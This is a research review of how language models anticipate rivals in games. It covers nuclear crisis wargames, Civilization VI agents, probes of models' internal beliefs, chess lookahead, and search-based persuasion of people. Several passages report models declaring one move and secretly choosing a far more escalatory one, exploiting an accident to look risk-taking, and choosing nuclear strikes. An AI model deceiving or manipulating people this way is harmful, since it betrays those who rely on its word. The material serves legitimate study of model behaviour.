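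This is recursive reasoning about what the rival believes, but it doesn't show that Claude had held back earlier for this purpose. Part of the pattern also follows from how Payne sorted the turns. Even if a player picked its declarations and actions separately at random, its highest actions would usually exceed its declarations, because few declarations would be that high.

The rules also limited what a false declaration could achieve. Neither player saw the other's declaration until both had acted, so a false one couldn't mislead a rival about the current turn and could only affect how the rival judged the player later. Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") could matter on the next turn, but the rival became less aggressive after only 27 percent of 285 such threats.

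Accidents also tested whether the models would think about how a rival would interpret their behaviour. On 46 turns, the simulation raised an action at the nuclear levels by one to three steps and told only the player who had chosen it. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested that they consider doing so. Some models reasoned that the accident would make them look more willing to take risks, and that they could use this. They seem to have given little thought to the danger that a frightened rival would also escalate.

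### Eighteen turns of restraint, then a strike

In the Regime Survival scenario, the two sides had 20 turns, and each was told that the other was trying to overthrow its government. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 17 it moved tactical nuclear weapons forward, as it had announced. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but launched a conventional assault, which is 80 points on the ladder.

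Before turn 19, Gemini considered whether GPT-5.2 might launch a full nuclear attack, but dismissed the threat as a bluff. It noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it said it would, and assumed that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's much stronger nuclear forces. Gemini predicted a maximum conventional effort (100 points), but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725 points).

The same thing happened in a game about a feared first strike. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but then forecast another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, at 950. In both games, Gemini identified the danger but gave it too little weight. This failure also appears outside wargames.

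Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but he leaves open whether it spent 18 turns deliberately lulling Gemini into a false sense of security. GPT-5.2 was just as restrained in its open-ended games, where it never took advantage of the reputation and lost every time to the other models. Its restraint therefore looks like its usual behaviour rather than preparation for an attack.

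GPT-5.2's private reasoning on turn 19 also fits a late reaction better than a planned trap. It wrote that "endgame logic dominates", that it was losing territory, and that turn 19 had to prepare for turn 20. It expected Gemini to expand its use of nuclear weapons and called its own strike a "matching move", whereas a player springing a trap would normally expect the opponent to be unprepared. GPT-5.2 did look one turn ahead, working out what would happen on turn 20 if it waited, but nothing Payne quotes from this game suggests it had been preparing the surprise since turn 1.

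Researchers could test whether GPT-5.2's early restraint was part of a plan by replaying the game with the deadline at turn 40. If it was, the model should play the first ten turns differently. They could also wait until turn 19 to tell the model that the deadline had moved to turn 40. A model reacting to the deadline should go back to restraint, while one that had prepared a surprise might still carry it out.

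The outcome is weak evidence of how good GPT-5.2's choice was, because the accident rule raised its strike from 725 to 1000, the highest option, which is full strategic nuclear war. In the first-strike game, an accident also raised its choice from 950 to 1000. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed territory. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of 1000.

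### What the last turn changes

A deadline should make a rival easier to predict, because you can work backward from a known end. If you are ahead on the last turn, your rival will lose unless something changes, and you will have no later turn in which to retaliate. You should expect a drastic move unless your rival cares about something besides winning.

Claude missed this in a game about mining rights, which would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Claude had forecast another conventional assault because GPT-5.2 had consistently chosen one before. Like the models that predicted how many players would join a project, Claude seems to have assumed a trend would continue instead of working out how the situation had changed.

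In another game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat and won outright.

Claude itself took advantage of a last turn in one of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2, declaring 175 on turn 40 but choosing 850. It could therefore have predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour from what it would do itself in the same position.

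GPT-5.2 was less consistent. Players in the open-ended games knew about the 40-turn limit, so those games also had a last turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one copy slowly lost territory and finished 0.48 points behind without ever going above 125. A slightly more aggressive move at the end might have won. GPT-5.2 seems to have responded to a story that spelled out the consequences of losing at the deadline, rather than to the last turn itself.

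In simpler games, models also seem to differ in how they respond as the end approaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that when the number of rounds was known, some models stopped cooperating in the last one, while others mostly continued even though nobody could punish them for cheating. Teo's small models treated the last round like any other, but Teo notes that larger models have stopped cooperating in the last round in other tests.

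The end may also be uncertain, and keeping a partner's trust is worth much less when the game is likely to end soon. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you cheat and never again afterwards. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, cooperating earns you 3 / 0.1 = 30 points on average, while cheating from the start earns 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If the chance is 75 percent, cooperating earns 3 / 0.75 = 4 points on average and cheating earns about 5.3.

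In an earlier study of such games, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros counted how often models mentioned the time horizon in explaining their moves. With a 75 percent chance of the game ending, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 explanations, up from 65 percent when the chance was 10 percent. An OpenAI model mentioned it in 3 of 10. In one explanation, the OpenAI model correctly stated the 75 percent chance and then decided to cooperate to build trust. Mentioning the horizon therefore doesn't show that a model has worked out its implications.

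### Why did nobody back down?

In the 21 nuclear crisis games, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models avoid giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules could explain more simply why players avoided concessions. If the rival chose a conventional assault, a player who chose a minimal concession would lose slightly more territory than one who returned to the start line. Under the rules, a concession helped a player only if it persuaded the rival to show restraint. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or encourage new challengers. Players might have avoided concessions for these reasons whether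 they looked many turns ahead or not at all.

In an earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also reported that several language models escalated conflicts in simplified wargames, even from situations that seemed neutral, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. That last weakness would make a particular rival much harder to anticipate.

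Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the escalation to the texts the models were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on these texts might predict that every leader will behave like the ones they describe. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

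In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that AI players may escalate because of the goals the game sets. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

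They ran each version only a few times, so chance may explain some of the difference. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It set no goals and let players invent moves, and they don't know which of these differences mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, separately varying the goals and the way players choose moves. Such an experiment could also test foresight if some rivals repaid concessions and others exploited them. A model that anticipates its rival should learn to make concessions only to rivals that repay them.

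Other simulations have had less extreme results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Payne's widely quoted figure, that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use, could also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. It counts every game in which a player reached 450 points or more, and threats against cities score 850 and 950.

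How researchers present a decision can affect whether a model will make it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would consider it as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give an official who asked directly.

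League and Dawson also found a clear case of a model failing to respond to its situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was probably repeating history, but an observer who saw only one game might have mistaken the invasion for a bold long-term plan. League and Dawson propose changing historical scenarios step by step to find out when a model stops following the historical record and starts reasoning about the new situation.

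### The rival that nobody was watching

Payne's players received an updated account of their rival every turn, but in the strategy game Civilization VI, an agent can have access to the information it needs and never look at it. Players build an empire over several hundred turns and can win in six ways, including through science, culture, religion and diplomacy. Liam Wilkinson of the Tony Blair Institute gave an AI agent 76 software tools for playing the game and describes the results in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026).

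By the middle of one game, the agent had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading into every city for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it could no longer stop the spread peacefully. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, but by a different route from the cultural victory the agent was trying to prevent.

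A human player would have seen signs of France's progress on the map and in the game's notifications. The agent received only the information it requested, and it didn't check French culture in time. Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect". In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent built up its science. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

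*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, analysed 23 games that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 played against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three. They were instructed to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but did so only every 30 to 75 turns.

Long gaps between checks leave less time to respond. Suppose a rival's plan becomes visible 60 turns before it succeeds, and stopping it takes 30 turns. You then have 30 turns to notice it. You will always notice in time if you check every 20 turns, but only 40 percent of the time if you check every 75.

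In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. The agents made no check in the last 20 turns of eight games. In the other 12 they did check, but some may have looked too late, and others may have failed to respond or had no good response left. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent checks might not have prevented many of the defeats.

The team also checked whether the agents carried out their own plans. The agents had to list concrete actions for the next five to ten turns in a diary. The team took 142 commitments, such as founding a second city, from 27 diary entries and looked at whether the agents had fulfilled them within ten turns. One unfulfilled commitment was to check progress towards victory. With half credit for partly completed actions, Claude scored 48 percent, GPT-5.4 63 percent and Gemini 66 percent. Allowing 20 turns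 raised the combined score only from 58 to 63 percent.

These scores don't show whether an agent forgot a plan or had good reason to change it. An agent should probably delay founding a city if an enemy army appears, for example. The diary instructions also required plans, so the agents may have listed some actions they had little reason to carry out. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could show the agents their unfinished plans every few turns and ask them to keep, change or drop each one. An agent that had forgotten its plans should then complete more of them, while one that had changed its mind should be able to say what had changed.

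## Why do models that read an opponent correctly still choose badly?

In two of Payne's nuclear crisis games, Gemini wrote about the coming attack but then forecast something milder. A player has to form a belief about its rival from what it has seen, then choose a move based on that belief. Either step can go wrong, and the moves alone don't show which one did. In 2026, several teams tried to find out by measuring models' beliefs separately from their moves.

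Earlier work had already suggested that models can fail when turning a belief into a move. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests, argued that predicting another player differs from adapting to them, and described open models that predicted well but adapted badly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can write out the right procedure for solving a problem but can't carry it out.

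### Reading a belief from inside a model

Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu give the most detailed account in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They used three games:

- **Repeated two-by-two games.** Two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- **An enlarged Kuhn poker.** Three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins.
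- **The Chameleon.** Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

The players were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In the main tests, they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

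As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction, such as the probability that the opponent will play A. Sobotka and colleagues used the activations from just before the model chose its move. For the repeated games, they fitted the weights on 2,600 games in which they knew the right answer and tested the probe on 800 others. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. The term means only that the activations contain the information in a simple form, not that the model uses it.

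A probe might also work out the answer itself from raw facts stored in the activations. To check, the team fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and past moves. This formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or identifying which of two types the opponent was. The probe did better than chance at both, so the model must have done part of the calculation.

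The team also asked the models directly what they believed. The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four of five tests: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the team had to use a cruder probe. People who ask a model about a rival may therefore underestimate what it has worked out.

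### Combining several inferences

The model's internal beliefs became much less accurate when it had to combine inferences. In one set of games, the opponent was one of two types. When the task required one inference, the prompt might state that the first type plays A 28 percent of the time and the second 63 percent, and the model only had to compare these figures with the opponent's record. When it required two, each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, so the model had to keep separate counts for each color. When it required three, the prompt gave only a payoff table for each type, so the model had to calculate each type's equilibrium strategy, estimate how the opponent was playing, and decide which strategy was closer.

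For the two larger models, the probe identified the type more than 75 percent of the time with one inference but less than 65 percent with two; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With three, accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. Accuracy declined in the same way with a more flexible probe, so the linear probe was probably not missing a belief held in a more complicated form.

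### How much should one move change a belief?

Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which you think are equally likely. The first type plays A with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. If you see A, the first type was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to play it, so the odds in its favour rise from even to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70 percent.

This calculation is called Bayesian updating. Over many rounds, it is easier to follow using the logarithm of the odds, because each observation adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Here, every A adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and every B subtracts the same amount. After A, A and B, the total is about 0.85 and the probability is 70 percent again.

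Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in the models' internal beliefs with the changes this rule requires. Llama's updates were about the right size early in the repeated games but too small later. (An update half the right size would raise the probability in the example from 50 to 60 percent instead of 70.) The correlation between actual and correct updates fell below half its starting level by round 10 of the repeated games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon.

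Underreacting late in a game may do little harm if the opponent never changes. If the opponent in the example is the first type, it will typically have played seven As and three Bs after ten rounds, which puts the log odds at 3.4 and the probability at 97 percent, so one more move hardly matters. Underreacting would do much more harm with an ally who had been loyal for ten rounds and was about to switch sides, but the opponents in this test never changed type. In poker and The Chameleon, the team also had to calculate the correct updates from the models' own predictions of how a player with each card or role would act, so the results for those games show whether the models' updates were consistent with their predictions, not whether they were right.

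The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to read from Llama's activations than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a rival could exploit this by behaving well at the beginning and end and cheating in between, but did not test this.

### From belief to move

To find out what the models lost by not acting on their beliefs, the team calculated the best response to each internal belief in 1,000 repeated games. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of the games.

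That percentage makes the problem sound worse than it is, because it includes gains of any size. The team compared the best response with the model's probabilities for A and B. If a model gave the better move a probability of 90 percent, always choosing that move would earn slightly more, so the game would count. The size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34. Best responses to its own internal beliefs would have scored over 97.

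Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the better move, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but it was much less reliable when B was better. The preference for A persisted even when the prompt listed B first.

The team also tested whether the internal beliefs affected the models' moves, by adding the probe's weights to the activations to push a model towards a particular belief about its opponent. In the repeated games, this brought its play closer to how it would treat such an opponent in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50 percent. Stating the internal belief in the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The models may also base their moves on activity that the probe doesn't capture. Sobotka and colleagues accept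 this possibility but point out that such a model would still be neglecting accurate information it had.

A similar gap appears in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 percent of the time, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 percent of the hazards. The study reports the difference as a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards because it flags too few cases.

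### Better moves when the belief was hardest to read

Sobotka and colleagues found that models did not steadily choose worse moves as the opponent's type became harder to identify, which suggests that playing well did not depend on identifying it. They measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's real type, this time showing them the payoffs in every version. The rate fell when identification took two inferences instead of one, but with three it rose to 94 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Qwen, above the rates for one inference.

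A player may not need to know an opponent's type. If your opponent has played A in eight of ten rounds, you can choose the best reply to somebody who plays A 80 percent of the time. The prompts with one or two inferences also listed several possible strategies, which may have distracted the models, while the prompt with three inferences listed none. Sobotka and colleagues suggest both explanations but haven't tested either.

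The choice of opponents may have made the three-inference version easier. Each type was supposed to play its equilibrium strategy, and in rock-paper-scissors an opponent who does that makes all your moves equally good. The same is true of one type in the team's sample prompt. Its equilibrium strategy is to play A about 51 percent of the time, and both of the model's moves then earn about 6.4 points. If the scoring accepted either move in such games, the rate would have risen even if the models had played no better.

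Whatever the explanation, a probe that can't find the opponent's type doesn't show that the model lacks what it needs to choose well.

### What changes when models can reason first

The three open models are small by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer immediately, without first working through what they knew. Sobotka and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, and with GPT-5.4 mini, which could not. The researchers could not access these models' activations, so they used the beliefs the models stated.

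In almost every test, the two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs. They identified the opponent's type better with two inferences than with one, possibly because the red and blue rounds gave them more evidence that they could use. Their updating still got worse over time, but more slowly, and their preference for one letter mostly disappeared.

The team tested payoffs only on GPT-5.4 mini, so we don't know how much the leading reasoning models lose by failing to act on their beliefs. Best responses to GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have earned more than its actual choices in 8.5 percent of games with two actions and 28.1 percent of games with three, which suggests that games with two actions are too simple to measure this loss.

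Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly with gpt-oss 20B. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid, with no opponent. The team decoded the model's belief and estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under that belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Yet after reasoning, a probe found the model's exact location in only 13 percent of cases, down from 35 percent. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use its belief better without improving the belief itself.

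The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the team had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The resulting formula predicted only 29 percent of unseen moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions.

### Wrong beliefs about opponents who react

When models do reason, several results suggest that their belief about the opponent is more often the problem. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a team based mainly at Columbia University had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of opponent. They interrupted its reasoning after every sentence to ask who it thought it was facing and what move it would make. For every kind of opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the intended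 move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief. The belief typically settled between 29 and 88 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, and the move only at 98 percent.

The model had particular trouble identifying tit for tat, an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had reached the right one earlier. As both sides kept cheating, it increasingly mistook this opponent for one that always cheats.

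That mistake is partly understandable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual cheating the two opponents look identical. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once. Suppose mutual cheating earns each player 1 point, mutual cooperation earns each 3, and cooperating with a cheater earns 0. Cooperating once then loses the model 1 point. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, it will cooperate in the next round, and the model can earn 2 more points per round by continuing to cooperate than it did under mutual cheating. A player in this position has to look ahead to identify its opponent correctly.

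GPT-5.4 also struggled more with forming beliefs than with using them. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), it chose moves in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Its opponents were programs that learned from its past moves, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent expected. GPT-5.4 picked the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when it used its own estimates of those expectations, and in 52 when the researchers gave it the true ones. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50 percent.

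Using the correct belief was easy in this game. If you are the seeker and the hider expects you to look in the first hiding place, you should look in the second. Forming the belief was much harder than in Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games, where the opponent's strategy stayed the same and counting its moves was enough. The two studies are therefore compatible. Small models that answered immediately made poor use of information about a simple opponent, while a stronger model that could reason made good use of information about an adaptive opponent but had trouble obtaining it.

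Xie and colleagues also had models write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing, but this did not reliably improve their play. In live matches of 50 rounds with reasoning switched off, the extra step raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points but made no clear difference when it was the seeker. It cut Qwen2.5-32B's score as seeker by about 27 points against a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones.

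### How well do moves match stated beliefs?

Smaller models often make moves that don't fit their stated beliefs about an opponent. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information. After each move, a separate prompt asked the model what it thought its opponent was hiding. Between 39 and 53 percent of the models' moves were best responses to the stated belief, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected from random moves. In the games where a model's moves usually varied with the situation, this share was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

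Kingston and colleagues warn that the two prompts differed, which may explain some of the mismatch. The prompt about beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the prompt for a move didn't describe the opponent.

In Zhang and Sarkar's level-k tests, by contrast, models' moves nearly always matched their stated expectations when the prompt described the opponent. Those expectations came from the same written reasoning that led to the move, whereas Kingston and colleagues asked for them separately. A model may follow a belief more reliably when it has just written that belief in its own reasoning.

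*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats a reasoning agent as one that infers its opponent's strategy and then finds the best response to it. That description is inaccurate for small models that answer immediately, so the paper's proof is of little use in predicting how they will behave.

Measuring how much a model loses by not acting on its beliefs also requires a fair comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, argues that the ideal player an agent is compared with must have no more information than the agent does. Otherwise the agent is blamed for not acting on something it couldn't have known. A fair comparison is therefore with the best response to the model's own stated belief, rather than to the opponent's true strategy, which the model may not know.

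### Future moves inside a chess network

The beliefs in these studies mostly concern a rival's card, identity or habits, and none is a forecast of how the rival will respond to the model's next move. Chess provides the clearest evidence that a network can represent later moves without an explicit search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution includes at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. A simple probe predicted the follow-up from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

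To test whether Leela used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for the square where the follow-up would land with those from a slightly different position. On average, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Replacing the activations for the unrelated square with the largest effect lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 37 percent. So Leela's choice of a first move depended on a move two plies later, at least in difficult puzzles that it got right.

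The traces Cruz found seven plies ahead were faint. When a puzzle had two good lines and he disturbed the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other, as a player comparing them would.

Even a network that looks ahead can fail to act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tracked which move the chess network Leela ranked highest at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these influenced its output. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

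Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, estimates who will win. In 97 percent of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. Comparing the two, which takes a search of only one ply, would have been enough to reject the mistake.

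## Does adding search or self-play training make models plan further ahead?

A language model might avoid mistakes like Leela's if a program tried out possible moves before the model chose one. It might also learn to plan by playing many games, as AlphaZero did. Researchers have tried both, and the results depend heavily on who plays the other side during the search or training.

### One search cycle for one message

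AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search to choose chess moves, and a program can also use it to choose what to say. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) applies it to arguments between a program and a person. Each cycle of the search has four steps. In this example, a language model plays the other person.

Suppose your landlord wants to raise your rent from $1,000 to $1,200, and a model helps you reply by drafting three messages. In message A, you ask for $1,100 and mention that you've paid on time for five years. In B, you insist on $1,000 and mention a cheaper flat nearby. In C, you ask why the increase is necessary.

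1. **Selection.** The program picks a message to explore, say B, which scored 0.6 in each of two earlier simulations.
2. **Expansion.** The model plays the landlord and answers that two other people want the flat. The program adds this reply to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The program asks the simulated landlord ten times whether they would now settle for $1,100 or less. Three answers are yes, so the position scores 0.3.
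4. **Backing up.** B's average falls from 0.6 to (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. If A's average is 0.55, the next cycle may explore A.

After many cycles, the program sends the message with the best record. When the real landlord answers, it moves the start of the tree to that reply and searches again.

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) used this approach to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The model playing the potential donor labelled each reply with one of five reactions, from refusing to donate to agreeing. To score a position, the program added a question about donating and asked the model to answer it ten times. *Planning Like Human* (2024) used the same kind of search, but had a model judge the other person's state several times and converted each judgement into a score.

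### When the simulated person is wrong

Ten answers from one model show how much its answers vary, but they are not like answers from ten landlords, because they may all share the same mistake.

Suppose a real landlord would agree to cut the proposed rent by $100 with 70 percent probability and by $300 with 20 percent probability. Asking for $100 is then worth $70 on average, and asking for $300 is worth $60. If the simulated landlord is too agreeable and accepts these requests 95 and 80 percent of the time, the requests appear to be worth $95 and $240, so the program asks for $300. Running more simulations would make its 80 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true 20 percent.

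If simulated people concede more readily than real ones, searching deeper can make plans look even better than they are, because the error compounds with each concession a plan needs. If a plan needs three concessions in a row and a real person would make each with a probability of 50 percent, it works 12.5 percent of the time. With a simulated person who makes each concession 90 percent of the time, it works 73 percent of the time.

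Search may also find tactics that fail against people if the simulated opponent reasons like the searcher. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one Claude agent offered to split the difference and another accepted. A program that used Claude to simulate sellers might learn to open with a very low offer and wait for the seller to suggest splitting the difference, but a human seller might stop replying. The simulated seller may also find an argument convincing because the same model wrote it.

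Developing strategies against several different opponents offers some protection, as it does in poker programs. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of improving strategies for GOPS, a card game in which two players bid at the same time. Strategies developed against four varied opponents beat their rivals by 0.87 points on average, compared with 0.09 for strategies developed against one fixed opponent, but results within each group varied by more than the difference between these averages.

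### What search adds in games

Light and colleagues also combined search with a language model in Avalon, where a secret evil minority tries to sabotage the others' quests. The model wrote a short computer program that estimated each player's chance of winning from any position, and tree search used these estimates to choose moves such as votes. The agent decided what to say without search, using a worksheet with questions such as whom it suspected and how it could cast doubt on them.

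When the team varied the amount of search in GOPS, agents played better if they could search more positions before each move, and those with better value functions gained more from the extra search. In Avalon, the complete agent won 61 percent of its games against ReCon, an agent prompted to think about what other players are thinking. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two agents also differed in other ways.

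People then played 30 games of Avalon, each with five copies of the agent. The people won 36.7 percent of the time and the agents 33.3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The people rated the agents better than humans at concealing their roles, but worse at reasoning and cooperation. The agents' votes depended less on their roles than people's votes did, which made their roles harder to guess. A player can conceal a role this way without planning several moves ahead.

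Search has a clearer advantage when a program can simulate the rules exactly. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lehrach and colleagues in which a language model wrote a simulator of each game and a search program used it. In most of the games tested, this combination beat a language model that chose its moves directly, but nobody can write such a simulator of how a landlord will bargain.

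Reasoning models can also search within their own written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that models whose reasoning contained larger game trees won more often at four-in-a-row. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more at its high effort setting than at its medium one. The team regards this as causal evidence that search improves play, but a higher effort setting may also change how carefully a model checks its moves. They also found that winning was associated with considering more candidate moves, not with looking further ahead.

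### Refining a move through simulated play

In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) built a search around levels of "I think that you think" reasoning. Llama 2 70B first proposed moves for a game without any information about the opponent. The program then prompted the model for several responses to an opponent who would probably play one of these moves. It calculated each response's payoff against a sample of the earlier moves and used the best responses as the next level.

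One of the games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Without help, the two allocations the model chose most often left two battlefields empty and could never win. The refined strategies did at least as well as the unaided ones at every level.

But when each level responded only to the one before, the strategies cycled. With eight troops and three battlefields, for example, 5-0-3 beats 4-4-0, 3-1-4 beats 5-0-3, and 4-4-0 beats 3-1-4. A player could keep adding levels forever without improving. A second version responded to a mixture of all earlier levels, and a third to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. Both were much harder to exploit than the first.

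The gains did not extend to every game. All three versions only tied with the unaided model in the 11–20 game, and none did clearly better in an auction where losers also pay their bids. Players in all these games choose once and at the same time, so the method can increase recursion depth but not lookahead depth.

### Learning from the results of games

The second approach changes the model itself. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, had copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The training signal came mainly from the games' own scores. For turn k of a game with K turns, it was

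A<sub>k</sub> = (r<sub>k</sub> + r<sub>k+1</sub> + … + r<sub>K</sub>) − b,

where each r is the reward received on a turn and b is the average total for players in the same role. If A<sub>k</sub> is positive, training makes the model more likely to respond as it did on that turn. An early sacrifice that leads to a win therefore gets credit for the win. Using a separate average for each role means that the second player in tic-tac-toe isn't penalised for having the harder position.

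After training on all three games, the model improved by 28.7 percent at Leduc Hold'em, a more complex poker game it hadn't trained on, and by 22.9 percent at a harder version of Hanabi. Training against a fixed expert carried over less well to other games. A model trained this way on tic-tac-toe scored 88 in that game when it moved first, compared with 75 for a model trained by self-play. At Connect Four, it scored 20, compared with 31 for the self-play model.

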